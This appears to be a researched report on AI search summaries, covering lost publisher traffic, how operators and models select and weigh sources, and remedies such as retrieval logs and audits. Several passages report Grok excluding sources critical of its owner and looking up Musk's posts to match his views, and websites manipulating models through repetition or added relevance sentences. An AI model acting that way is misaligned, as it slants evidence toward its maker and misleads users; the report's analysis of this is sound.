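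People sent to AI Mode clicked only 0.36 times per search and rated it around 3. Many left the study or installed other extensions to get the old results page back, so those who remained were no longer a random group. The people who disliked AI Mode most had probably gone, which would make its ratings too high.

### Visits to Wikipedia

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan measured the effect from the publisher's side. Google made overviews a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024 but didn't begin doing so in the European Union until early 2025. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while most readers of the German and French editions are in Europe. The researchers therefore compared English articles with the German and French versions of the same articles, from December 2023 to December 2024. These are the average monthly visits per article from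 search engines:

| Articles | Before May 2024 | From May 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, matched with German | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |
| English, matched with French | 4,305 | 3,625 | −15.8% |
| French | 578 | 511 | −11.5% |

The English articles lost almost 16% of their search visits, but the German versions lost almost 11% without overviews. The method, called difference-in-differences, attributes only the additional English loss to the overviews:

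$$\frac{3{,}559.10 \,/\, 4{,}222.13}{556.75 \,/\, 624.45} - 1 \approx -5.45\%$$

The same calculation with the French articles gives −4.82%. The researchers obtained these figures from a regression, which also provides margins of error:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{i,l,m}] = \exp(\alpha_{i,l} + \delta_m + \beta \cdot \text{English}_l \cdot \text{Post}_m)$$

Here R is the number of search visits to article i in language l and month m. α accounts for the usual popularity of each language version of the article, and δ accounts for changes that affect both languages in a given month. English is 1 for English articles and 0 otherwise, and Post is 1 from May 2024 onwards and 0 before then, so β measures the additional change for English articles from that month. For the German comparison, β is −0.0561, and exp(−0.0561) − 1 is again −5.45%.

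This is much less than the roughly 15% that Xu and colleagues cite from the same research, but it still amounts to about 100 million fewer visits to English Wikipedia each month.

The calculation assumes that English and German traffic would have changed in proportion without the overviews. Agarwal and Sen object that something else could have affected English traffic at the same time. For example, if English speakers had taken up chatbots faster in 2024, the method would count the lost visits as Google's effect. The result also depends on the comparison used, and a shorter one with Japanese articles gives a fall of 16.5%. The German result stays clearly below zero only if later departures from the assumption were at most 40% as large as the biggest change before May 2024. The evidence for a fall is therefore fairly good, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

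Wikipedia's fall of about 5% and the experiment's 38% describe different things. If the whole Wikipedia loss had come from readers in the United States, it would be about 13% of their search visits. The comparable figure from the experiment is the 19% loss over all searches.

Some websites may even gain. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan mention a study that found more comments and commenters on Reddit after overviews appeared. Overviews cite Reddit very often, but it doesn't usually rank near the top of the ordinary results, so it had more visibility to gain than Wikipedia did.

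### Visits to news sites

News publishers have reported much larger losses. The University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* reports that visits from Google Search to more than 2,500 news sites fell by 33% between November 2024 and November 2025. Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism published the data, which came from the analytics company Chartbeat. According to The Nation Thailand's *Social media overtakes news websites as AI reshapes global media*, the institute's Digital News Report of June 2026 repeats the 33% figure and gives 38% for the United States, but doesn't conclude that AI alone was responsible.

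These figures show only that the fall happened while overviews were spreading. Visits from Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles on phones, fell by 21% over the same year, and summaries above search results can't easily explain that. The size of the fall in search visits also depends on the starting month. Tobitt (2026), in *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025*, notes that they were down only 21% since May 2023. This implies they were about 18% higher in November 2024 than in May 2023, perhaps because of the US presidential election, so part of the fall may be a return from an unusual peak.

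Chatbots also seem to send few readers to news sites. In a Reuters Institute survey across 27 countries and regions, 4% of people said they always or often click from chatbots to the original sources, compared with 19% for search engines, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low*. Most people don't use chatbots for news at all, which explains much of the gap. Among those who do, the figure is 42%, the Global Investigative Journalism Network reports. These figures are self-reported.

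### The feared loop

Many people fear that these losses will compound. Publishers with fewer visits earn less and do less original work, so the AI layer has worse sources and gives worse answers. Sadeddine and colleagues describe an extreme version in which both the web and the language models that depend on it collapse.

The strongest evidence is for the loss of visits, which probably also reduces income, at least for websites that rely on advertising. In their audit of AI Overviews, Xu and colleagues found that at least 50.6% of the cited pages carried display advertising. Google's own advertisements still appeared on results pages with overviews, sometimes above the overview. In their experiment, Agarwal and Sen found that overviews caused no reduction in clicks on advertisements, but people clicked on too few of them to rule out a small effect.

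Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan calculated what the lost visits would be worth to a website like Wikipedia if it sold advertising. At about $9 to $31 per thousand page views, the loss would be $0.9 million to $3.1 million a month.

Most of the evidence that lost income leads to less original work consists of individual cases. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Business Insider cut 21% of its staff after its search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025. But Google introduced overviews in the United States only in the last of those years, so they can't account for the whole fall. Xu and colleagues report that the travel blog The Planet D shut down after losing 90% of its traffic when overviews arrived. Journalists naturally report the most severe cases, so we can't infer much from them about the typical publisher.

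Volunteers don't need the income, but they may write less if fewer people read their work. The evidence is mixed and concerns chatbots, not overviews. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) found no significant change in the number of Wikipedia editors in most languages after ChatGPT's release. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, 2025) compared popular articles that resembled ChatGPT's answers with popular articles that didn't. According to Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, recently created articles that resembled ChatGPT's answers lost more readers, but the evidence that people edited them less was weaker. They also cite two studies that found people asked fewer questions after ChatGPT's launch on Stack Overflow, a programming forum where a chatbot can replace both the visit and the contribution.

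Researchers haven't shown that answers have become worse because publishers produce less. One reason to worry is that AI systems already cite pages written by AI. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (Zhen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Allaham and Diakopoulos audited four AI search engines in 2026 and found that all four cited AI-generated pages, which made up about 16% of the cited sources.

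If a model wrote a page from its weights, a citation to that page sends the reader to the kind of unsourced text that citations were supposed to improve on. An AI-generated page can still be accurate, and the audit doesn't show that these pages replaced better ones.

### Blocking crawlers and opting out of summaries

A publisher can add instructions to its website's robots.txt file asking AI companies not to collect its pages, but this works only if the companies cooperate. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect publishers' decisions to opt out of text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of their pages.

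A chatbot is unlikely to send readers to pages it can't read, so a newspaper that blocks it may lose readers. Blocking may also fail to keep the newspaper's reporting out of answers, because the chatbot can still use and credit other websites that repeat it.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority has proposed giving publishers more control over whether Google can use their pages in AI Overviews. Stronach reports in *Study: Google AI Overviews slash clicks by 40%* that Google will test its new controls in the UK before introducing them worldwide. The article quotes Tim Cowen, a competition lawyer and co-founder of the Movement for an Open Web, who calls the rules only a first step. He objects that they give publishers no way to earn money from AI uses of their work, and that it's unclear how the rules would be enforced against Google.

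Opting out may also do little for a publisher's traffic. If one newspaper withdraws, Google can write the overview from other sources. The newspaper then loses its link, and the overview still draws readers away from the results. Agarwal and Sen add that it's unclear how opting out would affect a site's position in ordinary search results over time. If so many publishers withdrew that Google could no longer produce an overview, they could recover their clicks, but each would then have a reason to return and be the only source cited.

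The European Commission is also looking at AI Overviews. Xu and colleagues describe the Commission and the UK authority as targeting the product directly. Agarwal and Sen mention complaints to European antitrust regulators. Their experiment shows that overviews take clicks from other websites, but they stress that this doesn't establish a breach of competition law.

### Licensing and litigation

Publishers can also license their work to AI companies. Sadeddine and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's agreement with the media company News Corp is worth $250 million over five years. They consider such agreements impractical for blogs and small newspapers, which can't negotiate with every AI company. Licensing could therefore direct money and visibility to publishers that are already large. It could also leave publishers dependent on the companies that pay them, and the payments wouldn't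 replace the subscribers they might have gained from visits.

The parties also have to agree on what to pay for. Payment per citation is simple, but citations are a poor record of which pages shaped an answer. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest paying each source by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. This is a weighted average of how much the answer improves when the source is added to each possible combination of the others. If two pages each contained only the one fact the answer needed, they would split the credit equally. Publishers couldn't check this calculation without the operator's help.

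Some publishers have gone to court. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, the *New York Times* showed that ChatGPT could reproduce articles available only to subscribers. Summaries are harder for publishers to challenge, because AI companies argue that a model does what people do when they read several sources and restate them in their own words. In Europe, companies have successfully defended collecting web pages for training under a legal exception for text and data mining.

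Agarwal and Sen's results could matter in copyright cases, since courts may consider whether a new use replaces the original in the market. But they measured clicks to all outside websites together, so a newspaper would still have to show that people read the summary of its article instead of the article.

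## Where the operator's choices shape the evidence

When people read a summary instead of the articles behind it, their view of the evidence depends on the system that wrote the summary. The system's operator can influence that view just by selecting and arranging true statements, each with a sound citation.

### Two accurate answers to one question

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, paired contested questions with real web pages that disagree. One question is whether aspartame, an artificial sweetener, is linked to cancer. A Medical News Today article reports a study that found a link, and a Reuters article from June 2023 gives more reasons for doubt. From these two articles alone, a system could write either of these invented answers:

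| Answer | Sentence | Cited article |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming | A large study found a 13% higher risk of cancer in people who consumed large quantities of artificial sweeteners. | Medical News Today |
| Alarming | A professor of biology sees strong evidence from animal studies that aspartame causes cancer. | Medical News Today |
| Alarming | In June 2023, the International Agency for Research on Cancer was about to list aspartame as possibly carcinogenic. | Reuters |
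| Reassuring | Regulators that have reviewed the available evidence authorise aspartame. | Reuters |
| Reassuring | The US Food and Drug Administration has approved six artificial sweeteners as safe. | Medical News Today |
| Reassuring | A French study found a slightly higher cancer risk in people who consumed more sweeteners, but could not prove that aspartame caused it. | Reuters |

The cited articles support all six sentences, and both answers cite both articles. The "13% higher" risk in the first answer and the "slightly higher" risk in the second almost certainly come from the same study. Even so, a reader might give up diet drinks after seeing only the first answer but would probably keep drinking them after seeing only the second.

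An operator can influence which impression the reader gets at nine points:

| Choice | How it could change what a reader learns about aspartame |
|---|---|
| Whether to answer | Without a summary, the reader would have to compare the articles. |
| Which sources are eligible | A rule that admits only health authorities would exclude both articles. |
| Which sources the system retrieves and cites | A search for "aspartame cancer risk" may return different pages from one for "aspartame safety review". |
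| How to weigh sources that conflict | The answer could rest on the new study or on the regulators. |
| What to omit | The answer could leave out that the study did not prove a cause. |
| Wording | "Critics" could replace the name of a sweetener industry association. |
| Placement | The regulators' view could come first, or in a part of the answer that the reader has to expand. |
| Personalisation | Someone whose emails mention cancer treatment could get a more cautious answer. |
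| Advertising | An advertisement for a diet drink could appear beside the answer. |

In the Reuters article, the head of the International Sweeteners Association called the cancer agency's review "not scientifically comprehensive." An answer could accurately attribute this criticism to "critics," but the reader would not learn that these critics represent companies that make sweeteners.

Operators make some of these choices directly, by setting rules for when an answer appears or writing instructions for the model. They make others indirectly, by training the model and choosing the search engine that supplies its pages. An operator may not know how its model weighs two conflicting articles until someone tests it.

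### Which sources reach the answer

Choosing not to answer is also an editorial decision. For example, Google's AI Overviews appear much less often for searches about politics than for searches about health, although that difference alone doesn't show why.

The sources a system cites depend partly on its operator. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) compared the pages that four assistants cited. Most pages were highly credible, and Perplexity did best, with an average credibility of 86% and 0.7% of its sources rated non-credible. GPT-4o cited the largest share of non-credible sources on the war between Russia and Ukraine. Qwen Chat cited the most unrated sources. Unrated sources aren't necessarily bad, and an operator that allowed only rated ones would exclude many small publishers.

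The wording of a search may matter less than expected for contested questions. Wan and colleagues searched for opposing statements, such as "Aspartame is safe" and "Aspartame is harmful". The two searches returned many of the same pages, and a search for a statement often found pages that argued against it. The system still had to choose among those pages.

A system can find a source and still leave it out of the text of its answer. In June and July 2026, Zhen and colleagues put 614 questions, mostly about products and services, to the apps and websites of four Chinese systems: ByteDance's Doubao, DeepSeek, Tencent's Yuanbao and Alibaba's Qwen. DeepSeek and Yuanbao, which mark their citations in the text, listed an average of 10.5 sources per answer, but about 3.5 of those never appeared in the text.

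Across all four systems, only 8.3% of the brands named in the cited pages also appeared in the answer. A short answer has to omit most of them, but a reader who takes it as a survey of the market sees only about one brand in twelve. The chance that an answer included a brand rose from 2.1% when one cited page mentioned it to 59.9% when eleven or more did. Frequent mention may be a reasonable sign of relevance, but relying on it favours brands that are already well known.

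### What makes a source convincing to a model

Wan and colleagues ran the first large experiment on how models choose between conflicting web pages. They gave a model a yes-or-no question and two paragraphs, one for each answer, and told it to use only that text. They then repeated this with other opposing paragraphs and in both orders. The win rate of a paragraph p that supports "yes" is

$$\mathrm{WR}(p, q) = \frac{1}{|N_q|} \sum_{p' \in N_q} \mathbb{1}\left[f(p, p', q) = \text{yes}\right]$$

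where N_q is the set of paragraphs that support "no" to question q, and f is the model's answer. A paragraph that prevails against seven of ten opponents has a win rate of 70%.

The researchers then edited the paragraphs. Adding scientific references or other information, or making the tone more objective, had little effect or made a paragraph less convincing. Making it more obviously relevant helped considerably, even when the only change was a sentence at the top stating that the text was about the question. As a control, the researchers added "Thanks for reading!" to the end.

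The five models in this experiment, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now outdated. The researchers also removed web addresses and publication dates, so the experiment couldn't show whether a model would give more weight to Reuters than to an anonymous blog.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested exactly that kind of preference in 13 open models. They took fictional people, buildings and organisations from an existing dataset and changed one fact at a time, such as a date of birth. Each model then read the original and the altered version as two tables. Since everything was fictional, the model couldn't know the right answer. The researchers first recorded how likely the model was to choose version A without any sources, and then named a source for each version:

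$$\mathrm{SP} = P(A \mid \text{both versions have a source}) - P(A \mid \text{neither has a source})$$

If naming a government registry for A and a social media user for B raises the probability of A from 50% to 70%, the preference is 0.2. On average across 7,440 pairs of facts, the models preferred governments to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. These preferences persisted when the models could reply that the question had no answer, an option most of them rarely used.

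Models could come to prefer a less credible source's version to a more credible source's when the less credible version appeared more than once. Giving a conclusion more weight makes sense if several independent studies agree on it. But dozens of websites might report the single French study of sweeteners, and counting each report as new evidence would exaggerate what scientists have found.

Real publishers also have reputations, which the fictional ones lacked. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) finds that models have consistent preferences among named sources, and that these preferences vary most among news outlets. An operator that switches models may therefore change which newspapers its answers rely on, even if the search results stay the same.

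Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether more recent models notice when a source's statistics are impossible. Their six models included three from Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which newer models have since overtaken. Each model read a workplace conversation in which four sources estimated the same figure, and then gave its own estimate. To measure how far one dissenting source moved the model, the researchers calculated

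$$\mathrm{SPI} = \frac{\hat{y} - c}{a - c}$$

where a is the dissenter's figure, c is the average of the others and ŷ is the model's estimate. A score of 0 means that the model followed the majority, and 1 means that it followed the dissenter.

In one case, an analyst put a company's customer retention at 49%, while the other sources put it at about 82%. The analyst claimed a 95% confidence interval of 48.97% to 49.03%, which is impossible with a sample of 2,400 customers. The interval should have been about four percentage points wide. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted in its reasoning that the interval was suspicious, but still estimated retention at 52% to 55%, which gives a score between 0.82 and 0.91.

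This was typical. When a source described a plausible method, adding impossible statistics increased its influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did. Jargon from the wrong field had almost no effect, so sounding technical wasn't enough to sway the models. When researchers showed them only the source's claim and asked for a statistical review, all six models nearly always spotted the impossible interval. They were far worse at spotting a subtler error in a marketing example, which the best model identified only 23% of the time. The reviews also criticised every valid claim, so a model that spots the error in isolation may be good at finding fault but not at telling sound evidence from unsound.

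Telling the models to think critically, as an operator might, did nothing useful. Pradhan and Goley then gave them a checklist of the exact statistical checks to make, and concluded that it produced only blanket scepticism. Their figures are somewhat more encouraging for two of the models. With the checklist, the influence of impossible statistics on Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 0.67 to 0.28, while that of valid ones fell from 0.68 to 0.50. For GPT-5.4, the influence of impossible statistics fell from 0.48 to 0.26, and that of valid ones from 0.58 to 0.54. But on three of the other models, the checklist increased the influence of valid statistics and did little or nothing to reduce that of impossible ones. An operator would also rarely know in advance which error to list.

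Pradhan and Goley's results seem to contradict the 2024 finding that references and scientific style hardly matter, but the tasks differ too much to show that models have changed. All four workplace sources addressed the question directly, so the model couldn't choose between them by relevance, and it had to produce a number instead of a yes or no. Nobody has shown that the same thing happens when a model reads web pages. If it does, a model answering a question about aspartame could give a precise figure such as "13% higher" more weight than its source deserves.

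### How much a summary changes opinions

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested how one-sided summaries on search pages affect readers. They recruited 2,004 US adults in April 2025 and registered their two main hypotheses in advance. Each participant saw a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. The page listed 12 results in random order, of which four emphasised benefits, four emphasised harms and four were neutral.

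About a fifth of the participants saw only the results. The others also saw a 100-word summary at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o had written the summaries from the same 12 results, after being told to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms, so the summaries added no information. The two answers about aspartame similarly draw on the same articles.

Participants then answered questions on six-point scales. This table shows how far each kind of summary shifted the average answer, compared with people who saw no summary. Cohen's d is the size of that shift divided by the typical spread between people's answers.

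| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | +0.38 (d = 0.25) | −0.40 (d = −0.27) |
| Intention to use it | +0.15 (d = 0.09), not significant | −0.35 (d = −0.21) |
| Policy support | +0.06 (d = 0.04), not significant | −0.34 (d = −0.23) |

Xu, Dash and colleagues report that the summaries moved all three outcomes towards the summaries' stance. This holds when the two kinds of summary are tested together, as the researchers had planned, but the effect on intentions and policy support comes mainly from the summaries of harms. The policy question asked about support for restrictions, so the researchers presumably reversed its scale, since otherwise a summary of harms would have made people less willing to restrict the product.

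These are small effects by the usual standards. With a d of 0.27, the average person who read about harms would have a less favourable attitude than about 60% of those who saw no summary. But an operator choosing between the two summaries would make a larger difference, since their readers' average attitudes were almost 0.8 points apart on the six-point scale.

Placing the summary at the top instead of the middle strengthened its effect on attitudes, but had no clear effect on intentions or policy support. Even for attitudes, the result was significant only for summaries of harms (−0.26 points, d = −0.17). So the summary's stance mattered more than its position. Summaries of benefits had more influence on people who knew little about the subject or generally trusted AI.

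The participants hadn't chosen the topic, and they couldn't open the results, which had invented web addresses. A reader who can open a familiar medical website might resist the summary. The summaries were also more one-sided than many real ones. Participants answered immediately afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effects lasted.

Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson studied ordinary rankings in a similar way a decade earlier, in *The search engine manipulation effect* (2015). In five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India, they changed the order of search results so that pages favouring one candidate came first. The biased rankings could increase the number of people who preferred that candidate by 20% or more, for example from 50 people in 100 to at least 60. The researchers could also disguise the bias, for instance by putting a page that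 favoured the other candidate near the top, so that few or no participants noticed it.

This 20% can't be compared directly with the effects of the summaries. Epstein and Robertson measured changes in preference among undecided voters, and in most of their experiments Americans judged candidates in an Australian election, about whom they knew little. Their participants could also open the pages. A biased ranking works partly by influencing which pages people read, while a summary presents an interpretation to people who read nothing else. Neither study shows that a search company has deliberately influenced opinions in this way, but both show that one could do so without publishing a false statement.

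### Personalisation

In these experiments, everyone with the same assignment saw the same summary, but a personalised system could give each person a different one. Silva (2026), in *Google's 'New Era for AI Search' May Threaten Democracy*, describes how Google's AI Mode, in almost 200 countries, can now draw on a person's Gmail, Photos and Calendar if they agree. Personalisation could be useful, because someone with a condition that makes a sweetener dangerous needs different advice from someone without it.

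Silva worries that people will lose the shared information they need to argue about the same things. If two people ask about aspartame and get answers built from different sources, neither can easily check what the other read. She offers this as an argument and doesn't measure how much the answers differ. The large audit of AI Overviews by Xu and colleagues, at Washington University, doesn't measure it either. They used a new browser with no history for each search, so they saw only what Google shows a user it has no history for.

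Personalisation also makes influence harder to detect. An auditor can ask the same question a thousand times and look for a consistent slant, but a particular user may get a different answer.

### Advertising in and around answers

Advertising gives operators a financial reason to care what an answer recommends, but they have mostly kept labelled advertisements separate from the answer. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements below ChatGPT's answers, and promised that they wouldn't influence the answers. In Xu and colleagues' audit, 164 of the 7,583 results pages with an overview also had a search advertisement. On 39 of those pages an advertisement came before the overview, and no advertisements appeared inside an overview.

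These numbers probably understate how often people see advertisements and overviews together. The audit used trending searches, mostly about sport and entertainment, but advertisers pay more for searches by people who want to buy something. Google also announced in 2024 that it would place advertisements inside some overviews.

Readers can tell from a clear label that a company paid for the advertisement, but not whether advertising revenue affected the answer above it. This matters more as people ask for advice. According to Silva, Google reports that people increasingly use AI Mode to plan and look for ideas, with searches that begin "where should I". She argues that regulators haven't settled how a company should disclose sponsored content in a conversation, where a recommendation can look like any other sentence. Google is also letting its agents make purchases, and an agent could choose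 a product without the person seeing the alternatives.

Some Chinese systems already combine answers with shopping. Zhen and colleagues found product or service cards in 16.6% of records from the Doubao app and 21.8% from the Qwen app, but none on the other six apps and websites. The shares rose to 84.2% and 71.9% when people asked for a comparison. Most of the cards in the Qwen app linked to Taobao, a shopping site owned by Alibaba, which also owns Qwen. Answers with these cards cited about 0.4 sources on average, so most gave the reader a link to a shop and no independent evidence about the product.

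The study doesn't establish whether sellers paid to appear in these cards. Even if none did, Alibaba can profit from a purchase on Taobao, and a label for paid advertisements wouldn't reveal that interest. The figures also depend heavily on what counts as a card, since counting videos would have put the Qwen app's rate at about 82%.

### Deliberate steering, side effects and outside manipulation

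The clearest case of deliberate steering involves Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's hidden instructions told it to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it. Even by that account, someone at xAI had deliberately excluded sources because of their claims. Readers could have checked every citation in Grok's answers without discovering the exclusion.

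A second Grok case looks more like a side effect. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's own posts before giving an opinion on a contested subject. When the programmer Simon Willison asked for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, Grok searched the social network X for Musk's posts about it before replying. Willison found no instruction to do this in the system's hidden prompt and thought it was probably unintended. xAI later said that the model, having no opinion of its own, had looked for the views of the company or its owner in order to match them. The company then changed the instructions.

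Outsiders can't confirm that explanation, but it is plausible, because a model that has learned who made it may infer whose opinion it should represent. The effect on the reader was much the same as if someone had ordered the behavior, since one man's posts became evidence on a question about a war.

The source patterns in the Chinese systems are harder to classify. In the Doubao app, a single website supplied 28.6% of all citations, which Zhen and colleagues attribute to a strong concentration within the ecosystem of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. ByteDance owns both apps. DeepSeek has no comparable video platform, and its most cited website supplied about 5% of citations.

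ByteDance may be deliberately promoting its own platform. It may also have better access to Douyin's videos than its competitors do, or the videos may suit questions about restaurants and hotels. The Doubao website's citations were less concentrated than the app's, so ByteDance can evidently answer the same questions with less reliance on one source. This doesn't explain why it designed the app differently.

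The app and website versions of a product can cite very different sources, even when no self-interest is apparent. For each product, Zhen and colleagues divided the number of websites that both versions cited by the number that at least one version cited. The result was about 0.5 for Doubao and DeepSeek, 0.3 for Yuanbao and 0.19 for Qwen. For 64.2% of the questions put to both versions of Qwen, the two cited no page in common. Someone who moves from a computer to a phone may get different evidence without knowing it.

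The study has limits. The researchers belong to an institute linked to Aidso, the commercial monitoring tool that collected the answers, and they obtained less data from the Qwen app than from the other systems. They also can't tell from their questions whether these Chinese systems follow official positions on political subjects, as people might assume.

Outsiders can also influence an answer without the operator's help. Wan and colleagues showed that a website could make its text more convincing to the models of the time by adding one sentence. Schuster and colleagues report results suggesting that publishing the same claim in many places could also work. They connect this to a 2024 investigation by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which chatbots repeated Russian disinformation and sometimes cited fake local newspapers.

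An operator's choices affect how well that kind of manipulation works, even though the operator isn't the one doing it. For example, flooding the web with copies of a report achieves less if the system groups those copies together. A company that trains its model on the preferences of human raters can also end up with one-sided evidence without anyone intending it.

### The case against suspecting the operator

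Search engine operators made editorial choices long before they wrote summaries, because no ranking is neutral. Epstein and Robertson's participants changed their minds after seeing only a list of links. Going back to ordinary search therefore doesn't avoid an operator's influence.

A summary may also use better evidence than a reader would find alone. Xu and colleagues found that the sources of AI Overviews were more credible on average than the full first page of results, though not more credible than its top few links. The sources were also more varied, with the five most cited websites supplying 20% of the citations in overviews, compared with 47% of the links on the results pages. Claims about health and politics had support more often than average (94.8% and 93.7%, against 89% overall), so there is no sign that Google takes less care with more serious subjects. However, Xu and colleagues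 mention an earlier study that sorted sources into broad categories and found that overviews used less credible sources than ordinary search.

Giving equal weight to every source wouldn't be neutral either. Most people would want a system to give more weight to a food safety regulator than to an anonymous account, and the models in Schuster and colleagues' experiment generally did. An answer about aspartame that treated the sweetener industry and the cancer agency as equally disinterested would mislead the reader. Wan and colleagues point out that people disagree about which websites are credible, so there is no single standard for judging which choices are biased.

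Operators' ability to steer answers also doesn't prove that they do. Overviews appear less often for politics, Doubao relies heavily on one source, and models prefer some newspapers to others, but each of these patterns has an innocent explanation that fits the evidence about as well as steering does. The February 2025 instruction to Grok is an exception because its wording made its purpose clear. xAI withdrew it once it became public.

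The small number of such cases is only weakly reassuring. Users found that instruction and the searches for Musk's posts because both appeared in Grok's output. If an operator hid both, users would see only an answer with accurate citations.

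## What could limit the operator's power

Readers can't find an excluded source by checking the citations in an answer. Someone else has to test the system, inspect its records, compare it with a rival or make its operator follow rules. Each of these remedies addresses only some of the operator's choices.

### Publishing what the system searched and read

Strauss and colleagues, who compared the pages that systems read with the pages they cited, want operators to publish a record of every search. It would list the queries, the pages retrieved, how the system reranked them and which ones it cited. Each page would carry an identifier, usually a short code (a "hash") computed from its address or file, and the relevance score that the system gave it. An invented record for the question about aspartame might look like this:

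| Page | Relevance score | Cited |
|---|---|---|
| News report on the French study | 0.91 | Yes |
| Regulator's safety review | 0.88 | No |
| Article on the cancer agency's decision | 0.84 | Yes |
| Personal blog | 0.35 | No |

Readers couldn't tell from the answer alone that the system had found the regulator's review but didn't cite it. One such case might be harmless, but if high-scoring pages from regulators went uncited in thousands of records, the operator would need to explain why.

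The record shows which sources a system retrieves and cites, but not how the model weighed two cited articles or why it called an industry association "critics". Pages the operator blocked before the search wouldn't appear in it. A relevance score usually measures how well a page matches the query, not how much the page affected the answer. A code computed from a page's address can't show what the page contained that day, although a code computed from its text could confirm a saved copy.

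The record also has to be complete, and OpenAI seems to have trimmed its logs. A law could require full records, but an inspector would need access to the operator's systems to confirm that nothing was missing.

Recording these fields takes little engineering work. Strauss and colleagues point out that common developer tools can already do it, in one case with a single added line of code. They also argue that operators could credit more of what their systems read. When two systems answered the same question, each additional page a system read was associated with 0.19 to 0.45 more citations, depending on the model. Models from the same company differed more than the companies did, which suggests that the settings affect how much a system cites.

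Privacy is a bigger problem, because a list of searches can reveal an illness or a debt, and a system that reads someone's email may put private details into its queries. Published scores would also help website owners manipulate the system, since they could edit a page, check its score and try again. Operators will also object that the scores expose trade secrets.

Different people could therefore see different parts of the record. Readers could see the searches behind their own answers, publishers could get totals for their own pages, and only auditors would see the scores. Publishers could still check whether an operator was honouring a licensing deal, one of the main uses Strauss and colleagues have in mind.

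Google already gives developers the queries and pages behind an answer, but not the pages the model rejected. Strauss and colleagues think customers in law, medicine and finance would pay more for fuller records, but concede that operators may withhold these without some protection from liability. In a summary of the study, they ask governments to require full retrieval logs in AI transparency rules.

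### Letting outsiders measure the errors

Auditors can find faults without knowing what caused them. Xu and colleagues at Washington University, who audited Google's AI Overviews, ask for clearer public rules on when overviews appear, measurable performance targets for each topic, and data access for independent researchers.

Their own study shows why access matters. They had to write software that imitated a person by typing each search one character at a time with random pauses. When Google asked for proof that the visitor was human, the software started again, up to 20 times. All the searches came from one location in Virginia, and the data covered a single 40-day period.

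Published error rates would need careful definitions. In the raw data, cited pages supported only 76.9% of claims about jobs and education. Many of the claims on this topic came from searches about school closings, where the pages had changed before the researchers saved them. Without those searches, the figure was 87.7%. A regulator that published the raw rate would have made the overviews look almost twice as unreliable on this topic as they probably were.

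Rates by topic also need a lot of data. The number of claims needed to estimate an error rate p to within a margin e, with 95% confidence, is roughly

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

Estimating an error rate of 11% with a margin of error of two percentage points takes a sample of about 940 claims, and more in practice because errors cluster in particular answers. Xu and colleagues had far more claims than that in total, but the beauty and fashion overviews they studied cited only 52 pages in 40 days. An operator could easily supply a larger sample.

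Operators could also improve a published score without improving their answers. If auditors check each claim against all the cited pages, adding citations raises the score. Not answering difficult questions raises it too. So auditors would have to report the number of citations and the share of questions answered alongside the error rate. A low error rate also doesn't rule out one-sided answers, since the two answers about aspartame contained no unsupported claims.

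The EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large search engines, including Google Search, to pay for an independent audit every year. Approved researchers can also request internal data to study systemic risks. But the auditors check whether the company has met its duties under the Act, which doesn't require an error rate for AI summaries.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) first proposed an independent audit of Google's ranking processes, according to its *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), and several publishers supported this. Google called the audit unnecessary and offered to lead one itself. The CMA settled for an implementation plan and regular compliance reports, but kept the power to commission an expert report later. The CMA's *Fair Ranking CR Compliance Reporting Notice* doesn't require Google to commission an audit, but Google must disclose whether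 anyone has audited its compliance and, if so, give the methods and results.

### Showing disagreement and keeping the results close

An operator could also design answers that make its choices about omission, wording and placement easier to question. An answer about aspartame could state that a large French study found a higher cancer risk, that regulators still authorise the sweetener, and that the study couldn't prove a cause. It could also quote the strongest source on each side and name the interests behind each one.

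The operator would still decide which disagreements to include. A useful answer has to show how much independent evidence supports each side, and assessing that requires the kind of judgment that readers wanted to check.

Keeping ordinary results beside the answer takes the operator little extra work, since it usually has the results already. Google does this with AI Overviews, but much less with AI Mode. However, both design changes make the answer slower to use, which gives operators a reason to avoid them.

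### Several AI layers over one index

If readers could choose between several AI layers, no single operator would control how they saw the evidence. Building a search index is expensive, so the simplest arrangement would be for competing companies to share one index and write their own answers from it.

A shared index limits how much the layers can correct each other. Suppose that a relevant page is missing from the index's results with probability q, and that each model ignores the page with probability m when it does appear. If the models make their choices independently, the chance that two layers both leave it out is

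$$P(\text{both omit it}) = q + (1-q)m^2$$

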